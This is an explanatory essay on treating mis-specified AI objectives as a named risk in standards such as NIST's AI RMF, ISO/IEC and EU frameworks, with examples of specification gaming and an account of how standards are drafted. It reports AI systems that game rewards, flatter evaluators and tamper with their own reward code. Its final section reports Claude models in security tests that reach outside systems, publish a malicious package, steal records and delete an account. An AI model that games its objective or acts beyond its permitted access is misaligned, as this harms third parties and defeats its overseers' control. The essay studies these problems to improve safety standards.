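# Mis-specified objectives as a risk category in AI risk-management standards

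## What it means for an AI system's objective to be mis-specified

A mis-specified objective is a goal that an AI system can meet while doing something its designers did not want. "Objective" here means the goal, metric or reward that people train or instruct the system to pursue. Designers must express what they want in a form a computer can use, usually a number to raise or an error rate to lower, and that form tends to leave something out. Researchers have studied this problem for years under several names, but it is a newer question whether AI standards bodies should list it as a separate risk, alongside inaccuracy, bias and weak security.

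### A car that never crashes

MITRE, a not-for-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, gave a simple example when it asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to add mis-specification to its draft guidance on AI risk (MITRE, 2022). Designers want a car-racing system that gets round the track safely, but they train it on a simpler goal, "don't crash", and the car drives in circles.

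Suppose developers train a self-driving car to lap a track using reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out actions, receives a score for them from a rule (the reward function), and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores higher. The reward function takes away one point for each collision and gives nothing for anything else, so the best possible total is zero. A car that attempts a ten-corner lap, with a 2% chance of hitting the barrier at each corner, loses about a fifth of a point per lap on average. A car that drives in tight circles on an empty stretch of tarmac, or never leaves the start line, loses nothing. Training therefore pushes the car towards circling or standing still, and more effective training makes that outcome more likely.

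The car has a perfect record on the only measure its designers specified, so it has not malfunctioned. This is why MITRE put "accurate" in quotation marks when it described systems like this.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, describes a boat in a racing video game that circled a harbour indefinitely, repeatedly catching fire, because circling earned more points than finishing the race. Points had seemed a fair measure of racing well. Adding points for progress is the obvious repair and may well work, but it can also move the problem somewhere else.

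### From intent to behaviour

Rudner and Toner separate three levels of specification. The ideal specification is a hypothetical, complete description of what the designer wants. The design specification is what goes into the system, and it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. The revealed specification is what the system does in use. In their example, a robot should ideally move a mug within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification might be a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place.

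For standards, it helps to split the level between designer intent and learned behaviour in two, because a requirement in words and a reward function in code are different documents, often with different authors. This gives four levels, in order: designer intent, written requirement, proxy or reward function, and learned behaviour.

When people turn what they intend into written requirements, they usually go wrong by leaving something out. They omit whatever seems too obvious to mention, such as the requirement that a racing car go round the track. They also can't write rules for situations they haven't imagined, which Rudner and Toner consider a particular difficulty for systems that operate at a scale outside human experience.

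A requirement can lose some of its meaning when it is translated from words into a numerical reward function. Amazon wanted a tool that would give high ratings to strong job applicants. There is no formula for a strong applicant, so the engineers trained the tool on the CVs of people Amazon had already hired, which made similarity to past hires the working objective. The tool learned to mark down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and the team took several months to discover this. It is unclear how far Amazon ever relied on the tool. Rudner and Toner interpret the problems of social media in the same way. Platforms trained their recommender systems to increase engagement, in the form of clicks and time on the site, and some users appear to find disinformation and extremist material very engaging.

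This fault is harder to see in large language models. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, using approval as a proxy for correctness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, cites an experiment in which such feedback made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers correct more often.

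At the last link, from reward function to behaviour, training tends to produce behaviour that exploits whatever gap the earlier links left. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Mis-specification is the fault in the objective that such behaviour exploits. The fault can exist for a long time before anyone trains a system good enough to find it.

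An objective can be a proxy without being defective. "Misclassify as few of these training images as possible" has served well as a stand-in for "classify any image correctly", and Rudner and Toner point out that much of machine learning's progress came on tasks where good-enough proxies were easy to find. A proxy is a problem to the extent that strongly optimizing it makes a system diverge from its intended purpose, and researchers now have some formal measures of that divergence.

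### Failures that look similar

A system can also pursue the wrong goal when its objective is correctly specified. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that gains reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and loses reward for visiting them in a wrong one. During training, the agent shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot, although the reward function never rewarded following itself. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it kept losing reward, even though it could observe its past reward.

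This case differs from the racing car in how the agent scores under its objective as written. The circling car gets full marks, while the sphere-visiting agent scores very badly.

The remedies also differ. In a grid game from the same paper, agents gather apples while monsters chase them, and they can pick up shields. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, but agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. Changing the training situations was enough, with no change to the reward. More varied tracks would not help the circling car, because circling would still score best on every track.

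Researchers draw the line between mis-specified and underspecified objectives differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes specification gaming to an incorrect objective and goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified one, which fits several different goals equally well on the training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats under-specification as a common cause of mis-specification. An auditor who had to file a failure under one heading would get different answers from the two papers. Checking how the behaviour scores under the written objective settles most cases, but some systems have both faults. Shah, Irpan and colleagues cite language models that were trained in settings that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and that occasionally went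 on to tamper with the code for their own reward.

Lack of capability is easier to recognise, since the system scores badly and does nothing coherent. When the researchers in the spheres experiment turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. A car that hits the barrier because it steers poorly also lacks capability. The distinction from mis-specification matters because better systems make fewer plain errors but seem to get better at exploiting a flawed objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find unwanted behaviours that their feedback rewards by mistake. A test programme that only counted errors could therefore show steady improvement while exploitation of flawed objectives increased.

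Deliberate misuse requires a person with bad intent. If a user orders the racing car to ram a rival, against the developer's wishes, the user is at fault, no matter how good the car's original objective was. The designer may also have bad intent, or may not care who gets hurt. The system can then do harm even when its objective perfectly matches the designer's intent, so, as Rudner and Toner say, closing the gap between objective and intent is necessary for trustworthy AI but not sufficient.

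### Specification, robustness and assurance

In 2018, safety researchers at DeepMind divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification concerns whether a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions. Robustness means that the system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means that the people in charge of the system can analyse and understand it. The scheme spread to policy work, where the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University built its series of briefs on it.

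For the racing car, work on specification would fix the reward, work on robustness would keep the car under control in the rain, and work on assurance would let an engineer see why it made its choices. A car could do very well on the last two and still be useless, because it could circle safely in the rain while its engineers understood exactly why. The best argument for treating specification separately is that good robustness and assurance don't make up for a bad objective, and may hide it.

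Goal misgeneralisation is hard to place in this division. CSET's wording is about behaviour, so it seems to cover goal misgeneralisation, but Shah, Varma and colleagues class it as a failure of robustness. A standards body that borrowed the word "specification" would have to decide whether it meant the objective that designers wrote or the system's resulting behaviour. DeepMind's later scheme, in the 2025 paper, sorts harms by the kind of remedy each needs, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It treats flawed specifications as one of two sources of misalignment.

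### Passing verification and failing validation

Engineers had terms for much of this long before machine learning. Verification checks that a system meets its specified requirements, while validation checks that it serves its intended purpose where people will use it. IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* summarizes the difference as building the system correctly versus building the correct system. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, refers to requirements that are "specified and agreed", but people can agree on a requirement that none of them would want to see met literally.

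Suppose the racing team's requirement is "no collisions in 100 hours of driving". The circling car passes verification because it meets that requirement, but it fails validation because it is unfit for racing.

If the requirement had been "complete 100 laps without a collision" and only the reward function had left out the laps, ordinary verification would have caught the fault, since the car completes none. Verification can expose errors introduced after the requirement is written. If the requirement itself differs from what the designers wanted, only validation can find the fault. The Amazon tool, for example, could easily have passed a check of its ratings against the company's past hiring decisions, because the bias was in those decisions.

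Validation can miss a mis-specified objective. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes its definition of validation from the quality-management standard ISO 9000, which calls for objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. Whoever states that use may forget the same things the designers forgot. Rudner and Toner worry most about mis-specifications that show up only after long use or at large scale. MITRE warned that trial and error may no longer be a safe way to find mis-specifications once systems move from toy environments to the real world.

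### Two meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" means different things in risk management and in discussions of mis-specified AI. ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning an organisation's objectives, such as its revenue targets, deadlines and legal duties. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) notes that this definition covers good as well as bad departures from what was expected, but uses "risk" in the narrower sense of potential harm. In mis-specification, the objective belongs to the AI system and is the source of the risk.

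NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) uses "objectives" in two senses. It describes an AI system as one that produces outputs "for a given set of objectives", and later describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives.

Confusing an organisation's objectives with those of its AI system can hide real cases of mis-specification. A racing car that drives in circles threatens its owner's plan to win races, so an organisation that lists threats to its own objectives will include it. But a recommender system that raises engagement by feeding some users extremist material may increase its owner's revenue. Unless the company counts its users' welfare among its objectives, it could follow ISO 31000 and still leave the problem out of its risk register, or record it as an opportunity. NIST defines risk by combining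 the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. This partly avoids the problem, because it counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment as well as to organisations. But the definition starts from a harmful event, and an assessor can describe such an event in full without asking what objective the system was given.

### Standards, frameworks and their force

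A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets agreed requirements or recommendations, often precise enough to check whether a product or organisation meets them. IEEE 1012, the standard on verification and validation, sets requirements for different levels of integrity, with more demanding checks for more critical systems. A framework is looser, arranging the work of managing risk under headings and leaving each organisation to decide how to do it. The AI RMF has four headings: Map (identifying risks in context), Measure (assessing them), Manage (acting on them) and Govern (the policies and responsibilities behind the other three).

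A profile applies a framework to one setting or technology. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) page lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST also published a companion roadmap, which lists work still to be done. Developers are not yet expected to act on a topic that appears only on a roadmap. NIST is now revising version 1.0 of the framework, so its contents could change.

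The requirements in these documents can go wrong in the same way as an AI system's objective. Rudner and Toner describe managers who want staff to understand a subject and require everyone to attend a yearly session, which the staff attend but mostly ignore. A rule that developers must "document the system's objective" could fail in the same way.

The AI RMF is voluntary, but Barrett and colleagues class it as "soft law", the norms and good practices that people have reasons to follow even when no law requires it. Some of those reasons come from courts and insurers. After an accident, a court may ask what a careful developer would have done and consult published guidance for the answer. An insurer can do the same before it agrees to cover a system. Barrett and colleagues expect the AI RMF to be used this way in high-stakes settings, much as organisations already cite NIST's Cybersecurity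 Framework to show that they took due care. Their forecast is reasonable, and if it holds, the wording of the guidance matters a good deal. A developer who never compared the reward function with the system's purpose is easier to fault when a widely used framework includes that comparison in its guidance.

Buyers can make guidance binding without a new law by writing a standard into a contract, so that the supplier has to meet it or lose the work. Governments are very large customers, and they also adopt voluntary standards for their own use. IEEE (1986) published a standard for software verification and validation plans, and the US government adopted it the following year in its own series of information processing standards, though still titled a guideline.

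Legislators can require a whole industry to comply with a named standard, which Barrett and colleagues say sometimes happens with soft law. Loose wording then becomes a problem, because a company that could be fined needs to know what evidence would show that it complied. The instruction "Consider whether the objective reflects the designers' intent" is reasonable in a voluntary standard, but it doesn't specify that evidence.

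## How standards bodies decide which AI risks to name

The wording of a standard can only help with a risk that the standard includes. Bodies that write AI guidance receive many more suggestions than they can use, and which ones they keep depends on procedure as well as merit, including who may propose a risk and who can remove it.

### NIST asks everyone and decides alone

Congress directed NIST to write the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST began in July 2021 with a request for information, a formal set of questions to the public. NIST (2021) asked how people who develop and use AI might address "the full scope of AI risk", and anyone could reply by emailing a completed template. The agency held a workshop in October and in December issued a concept paper outlining the framework.

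The concept paper stage was probably the best time to propose a new risk, because there was no draft text to replace and NIST (2021) invited reviewers to suggest specific topics. Two full drafts followed in 2022, each with written comments and a workshop, according to the timeline in NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021). Comments on the first draft were due by 29 April so that NIST could use them in the second. By the time version 1.0 came out in January 2023, NIST had received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations.

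NIST's staff read the comments and decide what to include, without a vote. A lone researcher can propose a risk without finding any allies, but if the staff leave it out of the next draft, the researcher can only submit it again.

Profiles go through a shorter version of the same process. NIST (2024) took comments on its draft profile for generative AI until 2 June 2024, about a month after releasing it. The agency refused confidential submissions and promised to post all relevant ones, so outsiders can compare what people requested with what NIST published. NIST lists about 80 submissions from companies such as Amazon and OpenAI, safety groups such as METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group of US states, and many private individuals.

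An idea left out of the framework can still go on the roadmap, and NIST accepts comments about missing roadmap items at any time. The ten top priorities NIST names there include better testing methods and guidance on trade-offs between desirable properties, but none is about how developers specify a system's objective. A place on the roadmap also doesn't guarantee that NIST will work on an item, since its involvement depends partly on its resources.

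### ISO and IEC need countries to agree

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through a committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute, so a researcher who wants an ISO standard to include a new risk has to work through one of these bodies or an organisation with liaison status.

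A national body, a liaison organisation or the committee's own secretariat can propose a new standard. The member countries vote on whether to take it up, and several must also promise to supply experts. Those experts write working drafts, and the committee then circulates a committee draft to its members for comment. National bodies next vote on a draft international standard. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text then needs technical changes, the members vote again on a final draft.

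The process is slow enough that related documents can be at very different stages. A page where NIST tracks this work for the US government refers to a new proposal for ISO/IEC 42005 (impact assessment), a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 (management systems), and a final draft of ISO/IEC 23894 (risk management).

The quarter rule lets a minority block a draft. If 30 countries vote and none abstains, eight votes against are enough. Countries vote on the whole document, so a committee has good reason to soften or drop a paragraph that a few countries dislike. It can also move the material into an informative annex, which sets no requirements. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition, on a substantial issue, from any important part of the interests concerned. This doesn't require unanimity, but it still favours risks that nobody objects to naming.

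A risk omitted from an ISO standard can stay out for years. ISO usually reviews a standard every five years, as Barrett and colleagues note, and its members then choose whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

NIST has begun to make it easier for outsiders to contribute to standards. In its pilot project on "zero drafts", the agency writes preliminary text, takes public comments, and then submits the result to a standards body (NIST, 2026). It has released two outlines so far, one on testing, evaluation, verification and validation and the other on documenting datasets and models. Someone without a seat on a national committee could suggest a check on system objectives by commenting on the testing outline, though the countries in SC 42 would still have to accept it.

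### The European Commission chooses the subject

In the European Union, the process starts when the European Commission, the EU's executive, consults the member states and then sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. They can decline the request, but if they accept it, its terms bind them. The Commission's May 2023 request for the EU AI Act covered ten subjects, including risk management. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. National bodies comment on each draft and then vote, and larger countries' votes count for more.

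The Commission then checks the finished text against its request and the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union. NIST and ISO have no equivalent step. A company that follows a cited standard gains a legal presumption that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Companies can still use a standard without the citation, but it loses most of its legal value. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. If it receives no adequate standard, the Commission can write its own "common specifications".

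Much of the decision about which risks to name is therefore made before the experts meet. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an expert who wanted to name mis-specified objectives would have to present them as a source of one of those harms. That is easy for something like Amazon's hiring tool, but a mis-specified objective that only wasted its owner's money would be out of scope.

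### What makes a proposal usable

None of this tells a proposer what sort of suggestion NIST is likely to accept. Barrett and colleagues tried to work that out in 2022, partly from what companies, public-interest groups and others had written to the agency. Their criteria are an informed guess about what NIST and its main audiences care about, and NIST never adopted them as rules. Guidance on a risk should be:

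- actionable and clear, which includes not imposing unreasonable costs or holding back beneficial uses of AI
- based on specific best practices and sources that people can cite, and that outside reviewers such as the US National Academies would probably accept
- compatible with the risk-management systems that businesses and agencies already run
- usable at the key stages of a system's life, from design to retirement
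- compatible with existing standards and regulations, including those of NIST, IEEE, ISO and the EU
- measurable, or at least documentable
- small enough to draft and review quickly
- separable, so that if one piece fails the rest can stand
- low in downside, meaning that people are unlikely to misuse it harmfully over the next ten years
- helpful to NIST in carrying out what Congress told it to do

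Guidance has to pass every test to qualify for version 1.0. Where Barrett and colleagues couldn't yet draft guidance that passed, they recommended that NIST put the issue on its roadmap for later versions or supplements. Their ideas for the roadmap included the specification of objectives.

Barrett and colleagues count something as "measurable, or at least documentable" if a person can check it, even if it doesn't involve a number. That person could be a programmer running an automated test or an auditor reading records. They also cite a request from the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre that NIST offer reasonable steps for situations where nobody can measure the risk. A developer of the racing car could write down what the car is for, what the reward function scores, and how the two differ. An auditor could check that record even if nobody could estimate the probability that the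 car would drive in circles.

The demand for citable best practices is harder to meet. In 2022, plenty of research described mis-specified objectives, but companies had much less to cite as an accepted way of checking for them. This criterion and the one on compatibility both favour risks that standards already cover. Privacy, for example, already had its own NIST framework, which drafters could borrow from. This preference is partly reasonable, because guidance with no known practice behind it leaves companies guessing. But it also tends to keep unfamiliar risks off the list because earlier standards left them out.

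A risk that fails one of these tests may still be serious. Barrett and colleagues describe their roadmap issues as critical topics that need more time. The requirement for small, quick pieces of drafting reflects how much they and NIST could do before version 1.0 came out, not how much damage a risk could cause.

### Causes, harms and desirable properties

The way a list is organised can also cause it to omit a risk. Some lists sort risks by the resulting harm, some by the properties a good system should have, and some by what goes wrong. A mis-specified objective appears in a different place in each.

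In the AI RMF, NIST lists examples of harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. Harms from mis-specified objectives would be scattered across this list. The Amazon tool would appear as discrimination against a group of people, the circling car as a loss to the organisation that owns it, and a recommender system that spreads extremist material as damage to society. A reader would not learn from the list that the same kind of mistake caused all three. Lists of harms are good for setting priorities, since they show who gets hurt and how badly. They are less useful for finding a bad objective early, because an assessor has to imagine the harm first and then work backwards.

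The framework also lists desirable properties, starting with "valid and reliable" and continuing with safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. Mis-specification fits best under "valid", since validation is about a system's intended use. A list like this puts the burden on the developer to show that a system has each property, even if nobody has thought of the particular way it might fail.

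That only works if the developer assesses the property against what the designer intended, which the definitions don't require. The framework takes its definition of accuracy from an ISO/IEC specification, which refers to closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". If Amazon accepted its past hiring decisions as true, a tool that copied them perfectly would count as accurate.

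The division of AI risks into specification, robustness and assurance gives mis-specification its own heading, but most cause-based lists are coarser. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that MIT researchers compiled from other people's frameworks, records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. According to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, the researchers attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to humans, and placed 65% after deployment and 10% before it. A human writes a bad reward function before deployment and an AI system acts on it afterwards, so two careful people could classify the same failure differently by both cause and timing.

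Classifying incidents by intent doesn't isolate mis-specified objectives either. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, uses the same categories for real events and lists 560 unintentional incidents, 416 intentional ones and 12 others. It defines an unintentional outcome as an unexpected result of pursuing a goal, which describes mis-specification rather well. But the category also includes many other kinds of accident, and the database's own example is a system that picks up biases from incomplete training data.

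Recent work at NIST has the same difficulty. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal documents now use for AI.) Nobody attacked or misused the circling car, and it works as built, so it fits only under "unintended actions". A draft from NIST (2026), open for comment until 18 December 2026, sorts threats to machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which leaves out mis-specification because it has no attacker. That is reasonable for a security document, but a company that treated the draft as its full list of AI risks would not examine its own objectives.

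A standard can use more than one kind of list, and the AI RMF already uses two. Drafters could add a cause without removing any of the harms or properties, but they would have to explain how the entries overlap.

### How often frameworks mention AI goals

The MIT repository gives the best available counts of which risks people name. For the first version, in 2024, the researchers searched several academic databases and applied inclusion rules set in advance. They then asked each document's authors to suggest others, and followed citations in both directions. This gave them 43 frameworks, classifications and taxonomies, from which they extracted each risk with a quotation and page number.

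They sorted the risks into seven domains and then into narrower subdomains. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported the share of frameworks that mentioned each:

| Subdomain | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Compromise of privacy | 61% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 59% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 12% |
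| Competitive dynamics | 12% |
| AI welfare and rights | 2% |

The subdomain closest to mis-specification is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", as worded by MIT CSAIL (the university's computer science and AI laboratory). FM magazine did not list it among the subdomains that appear in more than half of the frameworks or among those that appear in less than 15%. This suggests that it falls in between and appears in some frameworks, but fewer than bias or privacy do.

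Among the broader domains, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" was the most common, appearing in 76% of frameworks, ahead of discrimination and toxicity at 71%. But the safety domain includes lack of capability and robustness, which 59% of frameworks mentioned. A framework could therefore count towards the 76% by warning about unreliable software without mentioning goals.

The small differences in the table mean very little. With about 40 frameworks, one document changes a risk's share by more than two percentage points, so bias, privacy and robustness are effectively tied. The counts also record only whether a framework mentions a risk, so a passing remark counts as much as a chapter.

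A bigger problem with using the goals subdomain to measure mis-specification is that its wording refers to an AI pursuing "its own" goals, while the circling car pursues the wrong goal its designers gave it. Someone sorting risks by this wording might well put the car under lack of capability, and would almost certainly put the Amazon tool under discrimination. The subdomain also includes systems that learned a wrong goal from a correct reward, which isn't mis-specification. Coverage of mis-specification could therefore be higher or lower than the figure for AI goals, and a reliable count would need a separate category.

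The sample also consists of documents written to classify risks, many of them academic and few of them standards. In December 2025, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks, bringing the total to over 1,700 coded risks. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an extension of the work to more than 1,000 governance documents. Governance documents are closer to the texts that companies have to follow, so they are a better place to look for the risks that official bodies name.

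### What the White House told NIST to remove

Governments can change these lists directly. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published on 23 July 2025, calls for NIST to revise the AI RMF to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The White House had invited public comments on the plan earlier that year, but the instruction did not come out of NIST's own drafts and workshops. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, so it cannot realistically refuse.

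The instruction doesn't mention mis-specified objectives, but it could still affect how the framework covers them. In a framework organised by harms and properties, a bad objective mostly appears as the harm it causes. Misinformation spread by recommender systems is a standard example. Without the word "misinformation", an assessor has one less prompt to ask what the system is optimising. The effect on cases like the Amazon tool depends on how broadly NIST reads "diversity, equity and inclusion". The framework describes fairness as including "concerns for equality and equity", so some of that text may have to change, although the plan doesn't tell NIST to stop treating bias as a risk.

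An entry that named the cause of a harm would still need support from someone at NIST, but it would probably be less exposed to political objections. "The objective may not match what the designers wanted" names no politically contested harm, and it would apply equally whether a conservative or a progressive thought the system had gone wrong.

Political direction also adds material. NIST wrote the generative AI profile because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required it, and still has the profile on its website although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Action Plan prompted NIST's work on incident management. It also calls on the government to use the US position in international standards bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation, so American preferences may affect ISO's lists too.

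The revision of the AI RMF has been slow. In March 2026, NIST still listed a revised framework among its future products. In a notice on its web copy of the *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST says a revised version is in progress and repeats the three deletions, without mentioning any additions. The agency's main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which it renamed by the end of September 2026, still lists the framework. By early December, NIST had announced no revised draft, so version 1.0 remains the text organisations use.

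Version 1.0 promised a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028, and the Action Plan has moved the revision ahead of that schedule. NIST could make only the deletions, or it could also take proposals for new risks. NIST changes the first digit of the version number only for major revisions, so a version 1.1 would suggest that the agency had done little more than delete text.

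## The case for naming mis-specification, and the objections

NIST already has several proposals on mis-specified objectives, the earliest from 2021, which it could use if its revision of the AI RMF adds risks as well as deleting text. The proposals all call for mentioning the risk but differ on what kind of entry it should be.

### What researchers asked NIST to add

In its 2021 request for information, NIST listed characteristics of trustworthy AI, including accuracy, privacy, robustness, safety and security, and asked whether any important ones were missing. CSET (2021) replied: "Add specification as a characteristic to the Framework." In a one-paragraph explanation, CSET said it thought NIST had already captured the other two parts of DeepMind's scheme, robustness and assurance, and gave a social media algorithm that promotes radicalising content as an example of a problem the list missed.

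The CSET brief by Rudner and Toner followed in December 2021. For any use of machine learning, it recommends asking what objective someone has specified and what perverse behaviour optimising for that objective could encourage. A standard could adopt those two questions almost unchanged.

Other replies to NIST's request discussed the problem in terms of large-scale risks. Englander, Wang and two colleagues (2021) warned that advanced systems may find novel solutions that satisfy the stated objective but not what people want, and that people may notice too late. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, pointed out in its *Response to the request for Information* that the White House budget office had already told federal agencies that an AI system's pursuit of its goals may diverge from the "original human intent". The institute wanted standards for how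 developers design a system's incentives. A bad objective could also contribute to any of the three broad categories of consequences that UC Berkeley (2021) used to organise its reply: risks to democracy and security, risks to human rights and well-being, and global catastrophes.

NIST published its first full draft in March 2022. In response, MITRE wrote a new technical characteristic, "Specification (Goal Alignment)", to go directly after accuracy. It would indicate how closely a system's accuracy or performance metrics match the behaviour people expect from it after training. MITRE objected that NIST had described accuracy as how well a model captures a relationship in its training data. That description suits a system that predicts, but not one that recommends or acts. MITRE would also have accepted a longer section on accuracy instead.

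*Submission to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposed a guiding principle called "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions". The draft gave guiding principles a softer role. The law firm Covington's summary, *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022), describes them as broad, qualitative social norms that should inform how people develop and deploy AI.

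Barrett and colleagues were more tentative. They listed "objectives specification" among some additional ideas that might need more research before NIST could consider them even for the roadmap. They proposed that NIST work on characterising and measuring it, as a set of practices under the existing heading of safety. But elsewhere in the same document, they suggested that developers consider refusing to build or deploy an advanced agent that could cause physical harm if there is a substantial chance of mis-specification that nobody can adequately prevent or detect. Their example is a system that only appears to share its developers' goals, so they use "mis-specification" more broadly than MITRE does.

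By 2024 NIST had placed "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under a category called Human-AI Configuration in its draft profile for generative AI. That category mainly concerns how people relate to AI systems, for example by trusting them too much. In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called for a separate Misalignment category, arguing that these risks need their own measurements and precautions and can arise without any human interaction.

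MIRI's category covers much more than bad objectives, including deception, manipulation, power-seeking and long-term planning. Its draft glossary defines goal mis-specification separately, as an incorrect or incomplete definition of a system's objectives. But none of the specific actions MIRI proposed involves a developer comparing the objective with its intended purpose. They deal with dangerous capabilities, security, outside audits and whether operators understand what a system is doing. Even if NIST had adopted them all, a developer could still have left the racing car's reward function unexamined.

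The type of entry affects what a developer has to do. If the standard adds a characteristic, as CSET and MITRE proposed, developers would show that each system has it, as with accuracy. If it adds a risk category, they would consider the risk and could record that it is small. If it adds a safety practice, they might apply the check only to systems that could hurt someone. A guiding principle, which GovAI proposed, would require the least evidence, so it would be the easiest to adopt and probably also to ignore.

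### The argument in four steps

MITRE came closest to giving a full argument, and the other submissions fill in parts of it. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. A system's score on a metric cannot show that the metric is the wrong one.
2. The harder training pushes on a flawed metric, the further the system's behaviour departs from designer intent.
3. Once a system acts in the real world or reaches many people, finding such faults by trial and error is no longer safe.
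4. Developers therefore need a separate check on the objective, and a framework should name the risk so that they carry one out.

The claim about scores is true of the metric the designers chose, but not of testing in general. The circling car will never lose a point for circling, however long the test runs, but anyone who counts laps will quickly see the problem. MITRE's proposed characteristic depends on this kind of second measure, because checking whether a metric matches the outcome people want requires observing that outcome in another way. This is easy for laps but very hard for something like "this person is better informed than before". The claim is therefore a good argument against relying on accuracy, but a weaker one against validation done properly.

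MITRE describes the ideal for optimisation as a perfect correlation between the metric and the outcome. Real proxies fall short of that, and a simple model shows why it matters. Suppose a platform ranks videos by watch time, and a video's watch-time score is the sum of how much viewers value it and how compulsive it is. Suppose also that these two qualities are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Among videos that score two points above average, the typical one is one point above average in both value and compulsiveness. Among those that score ten points above average, the typical one is five points above average in both, so the gap between score and value has grown from one point to five.

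In that model, viewers are still better off with the top-scoring videos, so a widening gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse outcome. The outcome gets worse when value and compulsiveness compete. If a producer can give up one point of value to gain two points of compulsiveness, the score rises by one and value falls by one, and a system that optimises strongly for the score will favour that trade whenever it is available. The premise would be safer with "can depart" instead of "departs". Rudner and Toner's own example of image classifiers, which work well with a simple proxy, rules out the stronger version.

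The strength of the case against trial and error depends on the kind of fault. Rudner and Toner say that developers usually catch the crudest faults, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug in its simulator, long before release. Faults that only appear at scale are harder to catch. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a recommender system that harms 0.1% of its users. In a trial with 5,000 people, that is about five people, whom the platform could easily miss. On a service with a billion users, it is a million people. Trial and error still works well for many systems, but this is a serious reason not to rely on it for the largest ones.

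The final step is the one I would expect a sceptical drafter at NIST to attack.

The premises show that developers need to check the objective, but a careful team could do that as part of validation, without a new entry. The case for naming the risk therefore depends on the claim that many developers will skip the check unless a document prompts them. This claim is plausible, given that Amazon's engineers took months to notice what their hiring tool had learned. But neither CSET nor MITRE offered evidence for the claim when they made their proposals.

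### Four incidents at Anthropic

A recent set of failures is a harder test of the argument than the racing car. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration.

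Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted at least one account. An internal research model broke into a neighbouring system after its own target shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar after it accidentally cut off its target and failed to abort the task.

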